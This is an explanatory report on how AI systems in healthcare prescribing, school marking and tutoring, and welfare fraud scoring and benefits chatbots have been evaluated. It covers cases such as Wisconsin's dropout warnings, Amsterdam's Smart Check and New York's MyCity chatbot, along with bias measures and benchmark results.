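A pilot in Utah relaxes supervision of an AI system as evidence accumulates. Since 5 October 2026, the system, made by Nolla Health, has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
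| 101 to 500 | Reviews every prescription afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

The system moves from supervised to autonomous action on the FDA's independence axis, while the possible consequences stay fairly limited. They aren't negligible, because some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy and the system has to find out whether the patient is pregnant.

The thresholds of 100 and 500 allow only modest conclusions. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3%. If they find none in 500, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians notice every serious error. If they caught only one in three, as in Biro's experiment, the limits would be about 9% and 1.8%. Acne prescriptions from a short list are probably easier to check than replies to patients'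 messages, and planting errors for physicians to find could confirm this.

The number of patients also matters less than what happens when physicians find errors. Five wrong prescriptions among the first 100 should delay the next stage. A new version of the model should probably return the system to an earlier stage, because the evidence from previous patients is about a different product.

Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote of that programme that physicians must trust such systems "have been rigorously evaluated before they are integrated into patient care" (Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). With staged release, part of that evaluation takes place on real patients. This is easier to defend for acne creams than for insulin, where even the first hundred patients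 could come to serious harm if a doctor approved a wrong dose.

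## Marking, tutoring and planning tools in education

Schools had software for evaluating pupils long before language models. In 1966, a program called Project Essay Grade predicted teachers' marks from features such as word count and punctuation. By 2015, more than half of US public schools had a system to predict which pupils would drop out. Researchers tested both kinds thoroughly, but in different ways.

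### Comparing a program's marks with a teacher's

The motive for automated marking was to cut costs. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1993 estimate that marking ten written answers cost about $30, while marking enough multiple-choice questions for an equally reliable result cost about one cent.

Suppose a teacher and a program each mark the same 100 essays from 1 to 3.

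| Teacher's mark | Program gives 1 | Program gives 2 | Program gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 55 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 75 essays. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but it also treats a difference of two marks as worse than a difference of one. It squares each difference, adds up the squares, and compares the total with what chance would produce:

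QWK = 1 − (observed squared differences) / (squared differences expected by chance).

Here 25 essays differ by one mark, so the observed total is 25. If the program had handed out the same marks at random, about 49 essays would have differed by one mark and nine by two, for a total of 49 + 9 × 4 = 85. QWK is therefore 1 − 25/85, or 0.71.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether the program is more generous than the teacher. It is the gap between their average marks divided by the typical spread of marks:

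SMD = (2.05 − 2.00) / 0.65 = 0.08.

Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed limits for these measures in 2012, and testing organisations adopted them widely:

- QWK of at least 0.70 between program and human.
- QWK no more than 0.10 below the figure for two human markers.
- SMD of no more than 0.15 in either direction.
- SMD of no more than 0.10 within any group of pupils, such as those with the same first language.

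The program in the example meets the limits for QWK and overall SMD. It would still fail if two teachers reached a QWK of 0.85 with each other, because the program's QWK of 0.71 is 0.14 lower.

The limits are conventions. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that 0.70 is used because a program at that level accounts for roughly half the variation in marks. It also describes a test question on which the program had an excellent QWK (0.86) and SMD (0.01) but did poorly on a third measure, which compares its scores with the average mark that many human raters would give. On that measure, the program's predictions removed only 25% of the error that would come from giving every pupil the overall mean.

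### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk, and school counsellors could use the labels to decide whom to help first.

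*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. About 97% of the low-risk pupils did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of the high-risk pupils. The system ranked pupils fairly well (AUC 0.80), but most of those it labelled high risk still graduated on time.

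The scores were too low for everyone, and most of all for White pupils. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had a score of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6. A school that worked up from the lowest score would therefore have helped White pupils before others at equal risk. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) instead criticized the system for raising more false alarms about Black and Hispanic pupils. Both findings can be true if false alarms are counted as a share of the pupils who graduated. In 2019–20, 75% of Black pupils and 94% of White pupils graduated on time, and base rates that far apart create the same conflict as in the dispute over COMPAS.

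Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped anyone by comparing pupils on either side of the cut-off. A pupil with a score of 0.754 was labelled high risk and one with 0.756 moderate risk, though the two were practically alike. If the high-risk label brought useful help, pupils just below the cut-off should have graduated more often than those just above it. The estimated gain in the graduation rate was 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6, so the label may have helped considerably or not at all.

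The benefit may be uncertain because schools didn't know what to do with the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave them no set instructions for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help pupils received. Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. Facts about schools and districts, such as size and budget, predicted dropout almost as well, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Sending help to those schools would be cheaper and easier to explain than scoring every child.

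Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023, after schools had used the system for more than a decade. The system was fairly accurate but had no proven benefit. In a letter to school districts, the department said it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and pupils.

### Language models as markers

Marking is a scoring use, so the older measures apply to language models unchanged. Results so far vary widely. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. In the 38 studies for which it recorded quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.70. Most studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and only three concerned primary pupils.

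Some of this variation comes from the human marks. If two teachers often disagree, no program can agree closely with both, so a low QWK may reflect poor human marking. Researchers also report results differently, and some publish only their best figure.

Newer models do better, but not always well enough. The table gives some results from *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), which tested 22 models without giving them any marked examples.

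| Model | Essays | QWK | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.43 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.47 to 0.55 |

The two best models scored above 0.70, but with only 50 essays their true figures could easily be below it. Average marks are not enough to judge a model. GLM-5.1 had an overall bias of just −0.01, yet it gave the same mark as the human in only 45% of cases.

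*Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the way university staff tend to use such models, with a prompt and no marked examples. Agreement with human markers depended on the model, the prompt and the institution, so a good result at one institution may not hold at another. The models also gave a confidence level for each mark, but these levels were uninformative, so a school could not use them to choose which essays a teacher should re-mark. Texas, which combines automated and human scoring in its state tests, sends uncertain answers to human scorers. However, its engine was built for those tests, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* measured agreement with human scores, among other things.

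Using a second language model to check the first may not help much. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), models marking university essays agreed with human markers no better than chance (quadratic weighted kappa between −0.04 and 0.02). The models' overall marks agreed somewhat with one another, so a school that compared only the models could have mistaken that agreement for accuracy.

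Extra training on marked essays seems to help more than careful prompting. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) found that older machine-learning programs agreed with humans better than prompted language models did, and that no prompting method had a clear advantage. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had been trained on 480 marked essays. The 12,100 test essays were written for the TOEFL English test by speakers of 11 languages. The model put 78% of them in the correct one of three bands, with a quadratic weighted kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.702, although it had not been trained on those essay topics.

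### Marks and first languages

Gayed's overall QWK just passed the old threshold, but only two of the 11 language groups, Turkish and Korean speakers, passed it separately. QWK for German speakers was 0.53. That low score isn't good evidence of bias, because QWK tends to fall when a group's marks are close together, and 61% of the German speakers' essays were in the top band.

The scores within each band are more worrying. Among essays that human raters had put in the same band, the model gave speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points more than speakers of East Asian languages, on a scale of 0 to 5. The model kept 66% of the East Asian group's lowest-band essays in that band, but only 48% of the European group's. The makeup of the training essays did not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written about equal numbers of them, but the model marked Korean speakers down and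 Spanish speakers up.

Gayed suggests that the model may respond to habits of style that have little to do with quality, or that the European group's essays may really have been better within each band. The public data can't settle this because they contain only the three broad bands, not the raters' original marks.

Gayed summarises a 2025 study of a specially trained GPT-3.5, in which Liu, Qi and Lu calculated the SMD for four of the language groups. The model scored all four more leniently than human raters did. For German speakers the SMD was 0.29, nearly three times the limit for a single group, and only the Spanish group met the reliability thresholds. Researchers can therefore still use the old limits to find a problem in a language model, but they do not apply them consistently. Li and colleagues, for example, compared their 65 studies only with the 0.70 mark.

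Hiding pupils' names would not prevent such gaps. According to *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o could often tell from an essay whether the writer was a native speaker. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, it made larger errors when marking non-native speakers if it had recognised them as non-native.

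### Behaviour plans for pupils with different names

Teachers also use language models to draft lesson plans, letters to parents and behaviour intervention plans, which set out how staff should respond to behaviour such as aggression. Nobody can calculate a QWK for such a plan. In August 2025 Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for children, published a risk assessment of four AI teacher assistants. It used a form of name-swap test on two of them, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini in Google Classroom. Using the same description of the problem, it requested 50 behaviour plans for pupils with names typical of White Americans and 50 for pupils with names typical of Black Americans.

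On the whole, the plans were more punitive for Black-coded names and more supportive for White-coded names. Gemini's plan for "Annie" recommended calm, non-escalating responses and consistent positive reinforcement. Its plan for "Lakeesha" stressed immediate responses to aggression, and its plan for "Kareem" did not mention positive reinforcement. Each plan looked reasonable on its own, and the pattern was visible only across many plans. A teacher who requests two or three plans a term has almost no chance of noticing it, so teacher review is a weak safeguard against it.

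Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the result, though Google switched off the shortcut for writing such plans. The disagreement is hard to settle without an agreed way to score how punitive a plan is. Requesting many plans under a single name would also help, by showing how much they vary by chance. The test did not cover how teachers used the plans in classrooms, and an experienced teacher might well change them. Even so, a biased plan could do lasting damage, because staff may treat it as an official record of what the child needs.

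For lesson plans, the more common danger is probably that every pupil gets the same mediocre or inaccurate lesson. Common Sense Media advised schools to use these assistants alongside an established curriculum and warned that new teachers may lack the experience to spot mistakes.

### Better practice and worse exams

An accurate and unbiased tutor can still leave pupils knowing less. Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised with or without help, and then everyone took an exam without books or computers. The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three conditions:

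- Pupils practised with their textbook and notes.
- Pupils could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT.
- Pupils could also use a tutor based on GPT-4. The researchers had given it the correct solutions and common mistakes for each problem, and told it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

| Condition | Practice score compared with textbook only | Exam score compared with textbook only |
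|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

If pupils with only a textbook had scored 30 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, those given the ordinary chatbot would have scored about 44 in the practice and 25 in the exam. Many of them just asked the chatbot for the answer. They did not realise they had learned less, so a pupil satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

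None of the older measures would have revealed this loss of learning either. If every group of pupils learns equally less, comparing the groups shows no gap. An accuracy test checks whether the chatbot's answers are right, but a pupil can copy a right answer without learning anything. The closest precedent is the Wisconsin evaluation, which examined whether pupils were better off as well as whether the predictions came true.

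The ordinary chatbot solved only about half the problems correctly, so its mistakes may have contributed to the poor exam results. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove one source of harm but might make copying more tempting. The tutor had the right solutions as well as instructions to give hints, so it is difficult to say which protected its users. It more than doubled practice scores but brought no clear gain in the exam. The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment doesn't show what pupils remembered months later.

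### England's product safety standards

England has unusually detailed guidance on such products. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), subtitled "product safety standards", is mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. The first version appeared in January 2025, and in January 2026 the department added four standards, on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

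The table lists the demands that are easiest to test. The last column is a judgement about who can check them.

| Standard | What the department expects | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The supplier names the intended users and uses, and has evidence for its claims | School, by asking for the evidence |
| Filtering | The product blocks harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages and with misspellings | School for a sample, supplier at scale |
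| Monitoring | It logs prompts and responses, and alerts staff to possible safeguarding issues | School, by entering a test message |
| Security | It resists attempts to get around its safeguards, and the supplier tests new versions before release | Mostly supplier |
| Privacy | It has a clear privacy notice, and any commercial use of personal data has a lawful basis | School can read the notice; only the supplier can show what happens to the data |
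| Intellectual property | The supplier does not train models on pupils' or teachers' work without permission | Supplier |
| Design and testing | The supplier tests with a diverse and realistic range of users, and the product performs consistently | Supplier; school can repeat prompts |
| Governance | The supplier has a risk assessment and a complaints procedure | School, by asking for both |
| Cognitive development | The product starts with hints and gives a full solution only after a genuine attempt | School, by posing as a pupil |
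| Emotional and social development | It avoids phrases such as "I think" and has time limits that pupils cannot bypass | School |
| Mental health | It detects signs of distress and directs the pupil to human help | School for obvious cases, supplier for patterns of use |
| Manipulation | It does not flatter, pressure or mislead users, or steer them towards paid options | School in part |

The standard on cognitive development addresses the kind of harm that Bastani and colleagues found. Under it, products should also count how often pupils hand over their thinking, for example by clicking a button for the full solution or pasting text into the answer box, and report this to teachers. But the department doesn't define a "genuine learner attempt", and a pupil might get past a simple check by typing any number. A low count doesn't prove that pupils are learning, and they can open a general chatbot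 in another window.

The standards contain few numbers. They list automated marking as a use of AI but set no minimum agreement with teachers and no limit on differences between groups of pupils. A supplier whose product has a QWK of 0.50 could argue that it performs as intended. The standards are therefore weaker than the limits testing organisations have used since 2012.

Suppliers mostly declare their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), whose planning platform has users in 2,300 schools, published a table of how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards. Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free lesson materials, claims to exceed them in Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*. Schools can use these statements to work out what to ask about, but they are not independent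 tests. People are still working out what the standards require in practice. In its *Call for Submissions*, the University of Oxford invites examples for an online guide it is developing with the department.

### Guidance in the United States and from UNESCO

US guidance covers how schools use AI more than how products should perform. In a July 2025 letter, the US Department of Education told schools and other grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI-based teaching materials, tutoring and careers advice. The letter asked that educators stay in charge and that tools be accessible and transparent and protect pupils' data, but it included no test for whether a product meets these requirements.

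The department now looks only for intentional discrimination, so a marking program that marked down Korean speakers without anyone intending it would be unlikely to concern federal officials. Behaviour plans that change with a pupil's name look more like direct discrimination, but it would be difficult to prove that anyone intended it.

States have taken different approaches. Washington advises people to begin with their own question, use AI, and finish with their own review and judgement. Ohio required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026. Such policies can set out when pupils may use a chatbot, but a district could comply without measuring how accurately a product marks pupils' work.

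UNESCO's 2023 *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* recommends that governments set a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with generative AI, and that schools and universities check whether a tool is ethically and educationally suitable before adopting it. The guidance isn't binding, and schools can follow the second recommendation only if they have the time and skill to evaluate the tools.

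### What a school can test without the supplier

A school has some advantages over the supplier in checking a marking tool, because it has its own pupils' work and teachers who know the marking scheme. Teachers could mark a set of essays without seeing the tool's marks, then compare the two sets of marks using QWK and SMD. Two teachers should mark some of the same essays to show how much agreement to expect. With about 200 essays, the margins of error would be roughly half those in the 50-essay test above.

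Differences between groups are harder to measure. If the teacher's and the tool's marks have a correlation of 0.7, the standardised mean difference (SMD) for a group of 30 pupils has a margin of error of about ±0.28, which is far too wide to show whether the difference is within a limit of 0.10. Narrowing the margin to ±0.10 takes about 230 essays from that group. Few schools have that many essays from Korean speakers, for example, so school groups or local authorities would need to pool their results, or the supplier would have to publish figures for each group.

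A school group could test whether a tool writes different behaviour plans when only the pupil's name changes. The test needs no real pupils, and the group could generate 100 plans in an afternoon. Reading the plans takes longer, and the readers should not see the names.

A school can't check whether a company trains models on pupils' work, or how it tested a new version before release. England's standards acknowledge that companies further up the supply chain have to meet some of the requirements, and make the company that deals directly with the school responsible for ensuring that they do. That gives the school one organisation to hold to account, even if that company depends on what the model's developer will disclose.

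A school can measure pupils' learning better than any supplier can. It could let some classes practise with the tutor and others without it, swap the groups for the next topic, and give everyone the same exam on paper. With only a few classes the result would be rough, but a fall in scores as large as the one in the Turkish school might show up within a term or two.

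## Welfare decisions, caseworker tools and benefits chatbots

Welfare agencies were scoring claimants long before language models existed, and a wrong score can push a family into debt. Many of the checks governments now run on their algorithms stem from one such failure in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), though other counts are somewhat lower. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

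The Netherlands now has a public register of algorithms and a standard human rights assessment for them. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a system in Rotterdam that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups more often.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

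In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications so that investigators could focus on those most likely to contain serious errors. The city wanted to show that this could be done fairly. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and in more than half of their cases they found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

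Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025. The city gave them several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

Amsterdam did most of what responsible-AI frameworks recommend:

- It chose a type of model whose scores staff can break down by feature. The 15 features included the applicant's assets and number of past addresses, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode.
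- It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, as the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry records.
- It consulted its data protection officer, an outside commission and the firm Deloitte, and all of them approved.
- It measured the bias of its human caseworkers as well as the model's, which few organisations do.
- It tried the model on past applications first, with no consequences for the applicants.

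A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates also advised the city. Its objections led the developers to drop age and several other features, but the council still wanted the project stopped. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no fairness measure could have addressed.

### Four measures and one choice

Amsterdam had to decide what "fair" meant for its welfare fraud algorithm. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model.

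| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look unfair to non-Dutch applicants and the last looks unfair to Dutch ones. As in the COMPAS dispute, this is because the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had files that warranted investigation, at least in the judgment of the city's staff.

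Amsterdam chose the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable choice, but it has a side effect. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the false positive rates would be

0.14 / 0.53 = 26% for Dutch applicants and 0.14 / 0.40 = 35% for non-Dutch applicants.

A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their file would still be more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch one.

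In the city's test on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The caseworkers' errors, by contrast, more often affected Dutch nationals and women.

The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Among people whose files had warranted investigation, they gave those with a Western nationality more weight and those with a non-Western nationality less. Among people whose files had been in order, they did the opposite. On the past applications, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the last row of the table grew. So did the gap between full-time parents and everyone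 else, which the city had not examined.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In November the city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

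The excess flags are the easier failure to explain. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the population. A threshold that suited the training data was probably far too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrong flags instead of 80, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped to determine whether the reversal was due to chance. But it would also have exposed more real applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them.

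The two published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely. If so, the city could no longer compare the model with caseworkers on the same people.

Fairness testing revealed bias in Smart Check twice and gave Amsterdam grounds to stop, though the case is sometimes treated as proof that such testing doesn't work. The correction failed because a result on earlier applications did not hold for new ones. Stopping did not make the process fair, since the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

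Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the aim was mistaken. He asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Chatbots that explain benefits could in principle help with that, as long as their answers are right.

### Chatbots that answer the public

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in late 2023 to explain local rules to business owners. Some of its answers would have led them to break the law. It said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. It also got the minimum wage wrong. The city added warnings and narrowed the range of questions, but kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes the small-business commissioner, who said of an airline's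 faulty chatbot that government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

Mayor Zohran Mamdani called New York City's MyCity chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* described the wider MyCity project, on which the city had spent $100 million, as "poorly managed". The chatbot advised businesses and ran on models that are now old, so its record is weak evidence of how often a benefits chatbot would be wrong today. The case does show that a city can leave a faulty chatbot running for almost two years after journalists publish its errors.

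The UK government tested its own chatbot much more thoroughly before release. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, using only guidance published on the government's website. Its developers scored answers on six criteria, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). They scored groundedness, meaning whether an answer sticks to the retrieved guidance, separately from factual accuracy and completeness. This is useful because an answer can be faithful to a retrieved page and still omit the exception that applies to the user.

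More than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat roughly 26,000 questions in two pilots. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy, as judged by subject experts and automated tools, rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only the questions it answers, out of 100 in-scope questions about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 get none, in which case the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

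These are the developer's own figures, and they cover all topics together, so accuracy on benefits could be higher or lower. The chatbot has been available in the government's app since March 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people used it in the first weeks and that its performance matched that of the recent pilot. The official launch notice, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), says that telephone helplines will stay open.

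### Testing models on benefits rules

Many claimants will ask a general chatbot instead. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests how well models answer questions about SNAP, the US food benefit programme. Policy experts checked the marking criteria for 459 scenarios. By October 2026, the company had results for 50 models that could search the web and hold a conversation.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
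| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.6% |

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model took about 30 minutes per question.

Vals AI's June study compared four ways of running the models. With neither web search nor conversation, the average score was 28.2%. Web search alone raised it to 32.7%, and conversation alone raised it to 52.7%. The gain from conversation is unsurprising, since eligibility depends on facts that people don't think to mention. Models did worst when the answer depended on a local office's practice, a recent change in the law, or several rules at once.

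The gain from conversation may be smaller in practice, because another model simulated the claimant. When Bean and colleagues tested medical chatbots, simulated patients got better results than real people. A real claimant may not know whether an adult son counts as part of the household, or may stop replying after a few questions.

Specialised legal tools don't necessarily solve the problem. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested commercial research tools on state unemployment-benefit law, and two of them answered correctly 58% and 64% of the time. The study also found an error in the US Department of Labor list it used as ground truth. When asked which states may recover overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment payments, Westlaw's tool named 21 states that weren't on the list. It was wrong about 20 of them, but the list had omitted the remaining state by mistake.

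### Assistants for caseworkers

A caseworker who knows the rules might catch a chatbot's mistakes before they reach a claimant. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and chose how many would be wrong, so the results don't depend on how good any particular model was.

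Caseworkers in the control group got 49% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate got 76% right, and those with one that was 53% to 73% accurate got 57%. The next table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers also had wrong suggestions.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
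| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

These figures make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. If it is right on a share a of the easy questions, caseworkers using it will get

0.85 × a + 0.30 × (1 − a)

of them right. That exceeds the 75% they manage alone only if a is above about 0.81. For the hard questions, the same calculation gives a break-even point of only about 0.17. A mediocre chatbot can therefore raise the average while making caseworkers worse at the questions they already knew how to answer. The figure for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them.

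In a study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers could not judge how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They also ignored much of its good advice, and those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "underreliance plateau", and it begins at about the accuracy that real tools have reached. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of the questions correctly.

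The test was harder than ordinary work in some ways. Participants were asked not to look anything up, and the suggestions cited no sources they could check. Participants thought only about half of the questions reflected their daily cases. The suggestions saved almost no time, since the median question took 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

Nava's chatbot, which gives citations, was available to 61 caseworkers in a 14-week pilot. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report that about 65% used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and that use declined over time. Evidence that it made the work less burdensome was inconclusive. Their headline claim of a 40% improvement in accuracy comes from the multiple-choice experiment, where accuracy rose by roughly 20 percentage points. The pilot did not establish whether clients received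 better advice or more benefits.

According to Stanford Law School, the British charity Citizens Advice uses an assistant called Caddy to draft answers for its advisers from approved sources, and a supervisor reviews every draft before it reaches the client. In an early trial, 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass on unchanged. A supervisor's review is a stronger safeguard than a caseworker's judgment alone, provided that supervisors have time to check each answer against the rules and don't approve it just because it is fluent.

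Letter writing is another common use. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a tool that writes to debt clients to confirm what an adviser told them. Advisers judged that over 45% of more than 500 letters were ready to send and another 47% needed only a few minutes' editing. The adviser had just spoken to the client, so an invented statement should be fairly easy to spot. But the figures are based on the changes advisers made, so they exclude any errors advisers missed, and doctors in Biro's experiment left serious errors in drafts they considered safe.

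The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers a much larger trial, in which 3,549 staff at the UK's welfare department used Copilot for office tasks. It uses staff surveys, econometric analysis and interviews to assess efficiency, job satisfaction and quality of work. Such methods can show whether staff like a tool and believe it saves time, but they would not detect a misleading letter sent to a claimant.

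### Wrong answers that leave no decision

Amsterdam could discover Smart Check's bias because each application had a score, a group and a result. An applicant who is refused also has a decision to challenge. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) explains that in California's version of SNAP, the written notice of a decision is often the only visible account of how the agency applied the rules, and claimants rely on it when they appeal.

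A wrong answer from a chatbot may not produce a score or a notice. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared models' answers with official guidance on topics including Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died. GPT-OSS-20B's answer wrongly limited the allowance to guardians of a child who has died, and excluded anyone receiving other benefits for the child. In fact, a carer normally has to qualify for Child Benefit to get it. A carer who relied on this answer would not claim the allowance, and so would have no refusal to appeal.

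*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) describes the set of more than 22,000 questions and answers that the Open Data Institute used to test language models. The institute's researchers generated the set from official web pages, so it is a better test of how models handle the published rules than of how they handle a confused question. The institute warns that the harm from wrong answers is likely to be invisible.

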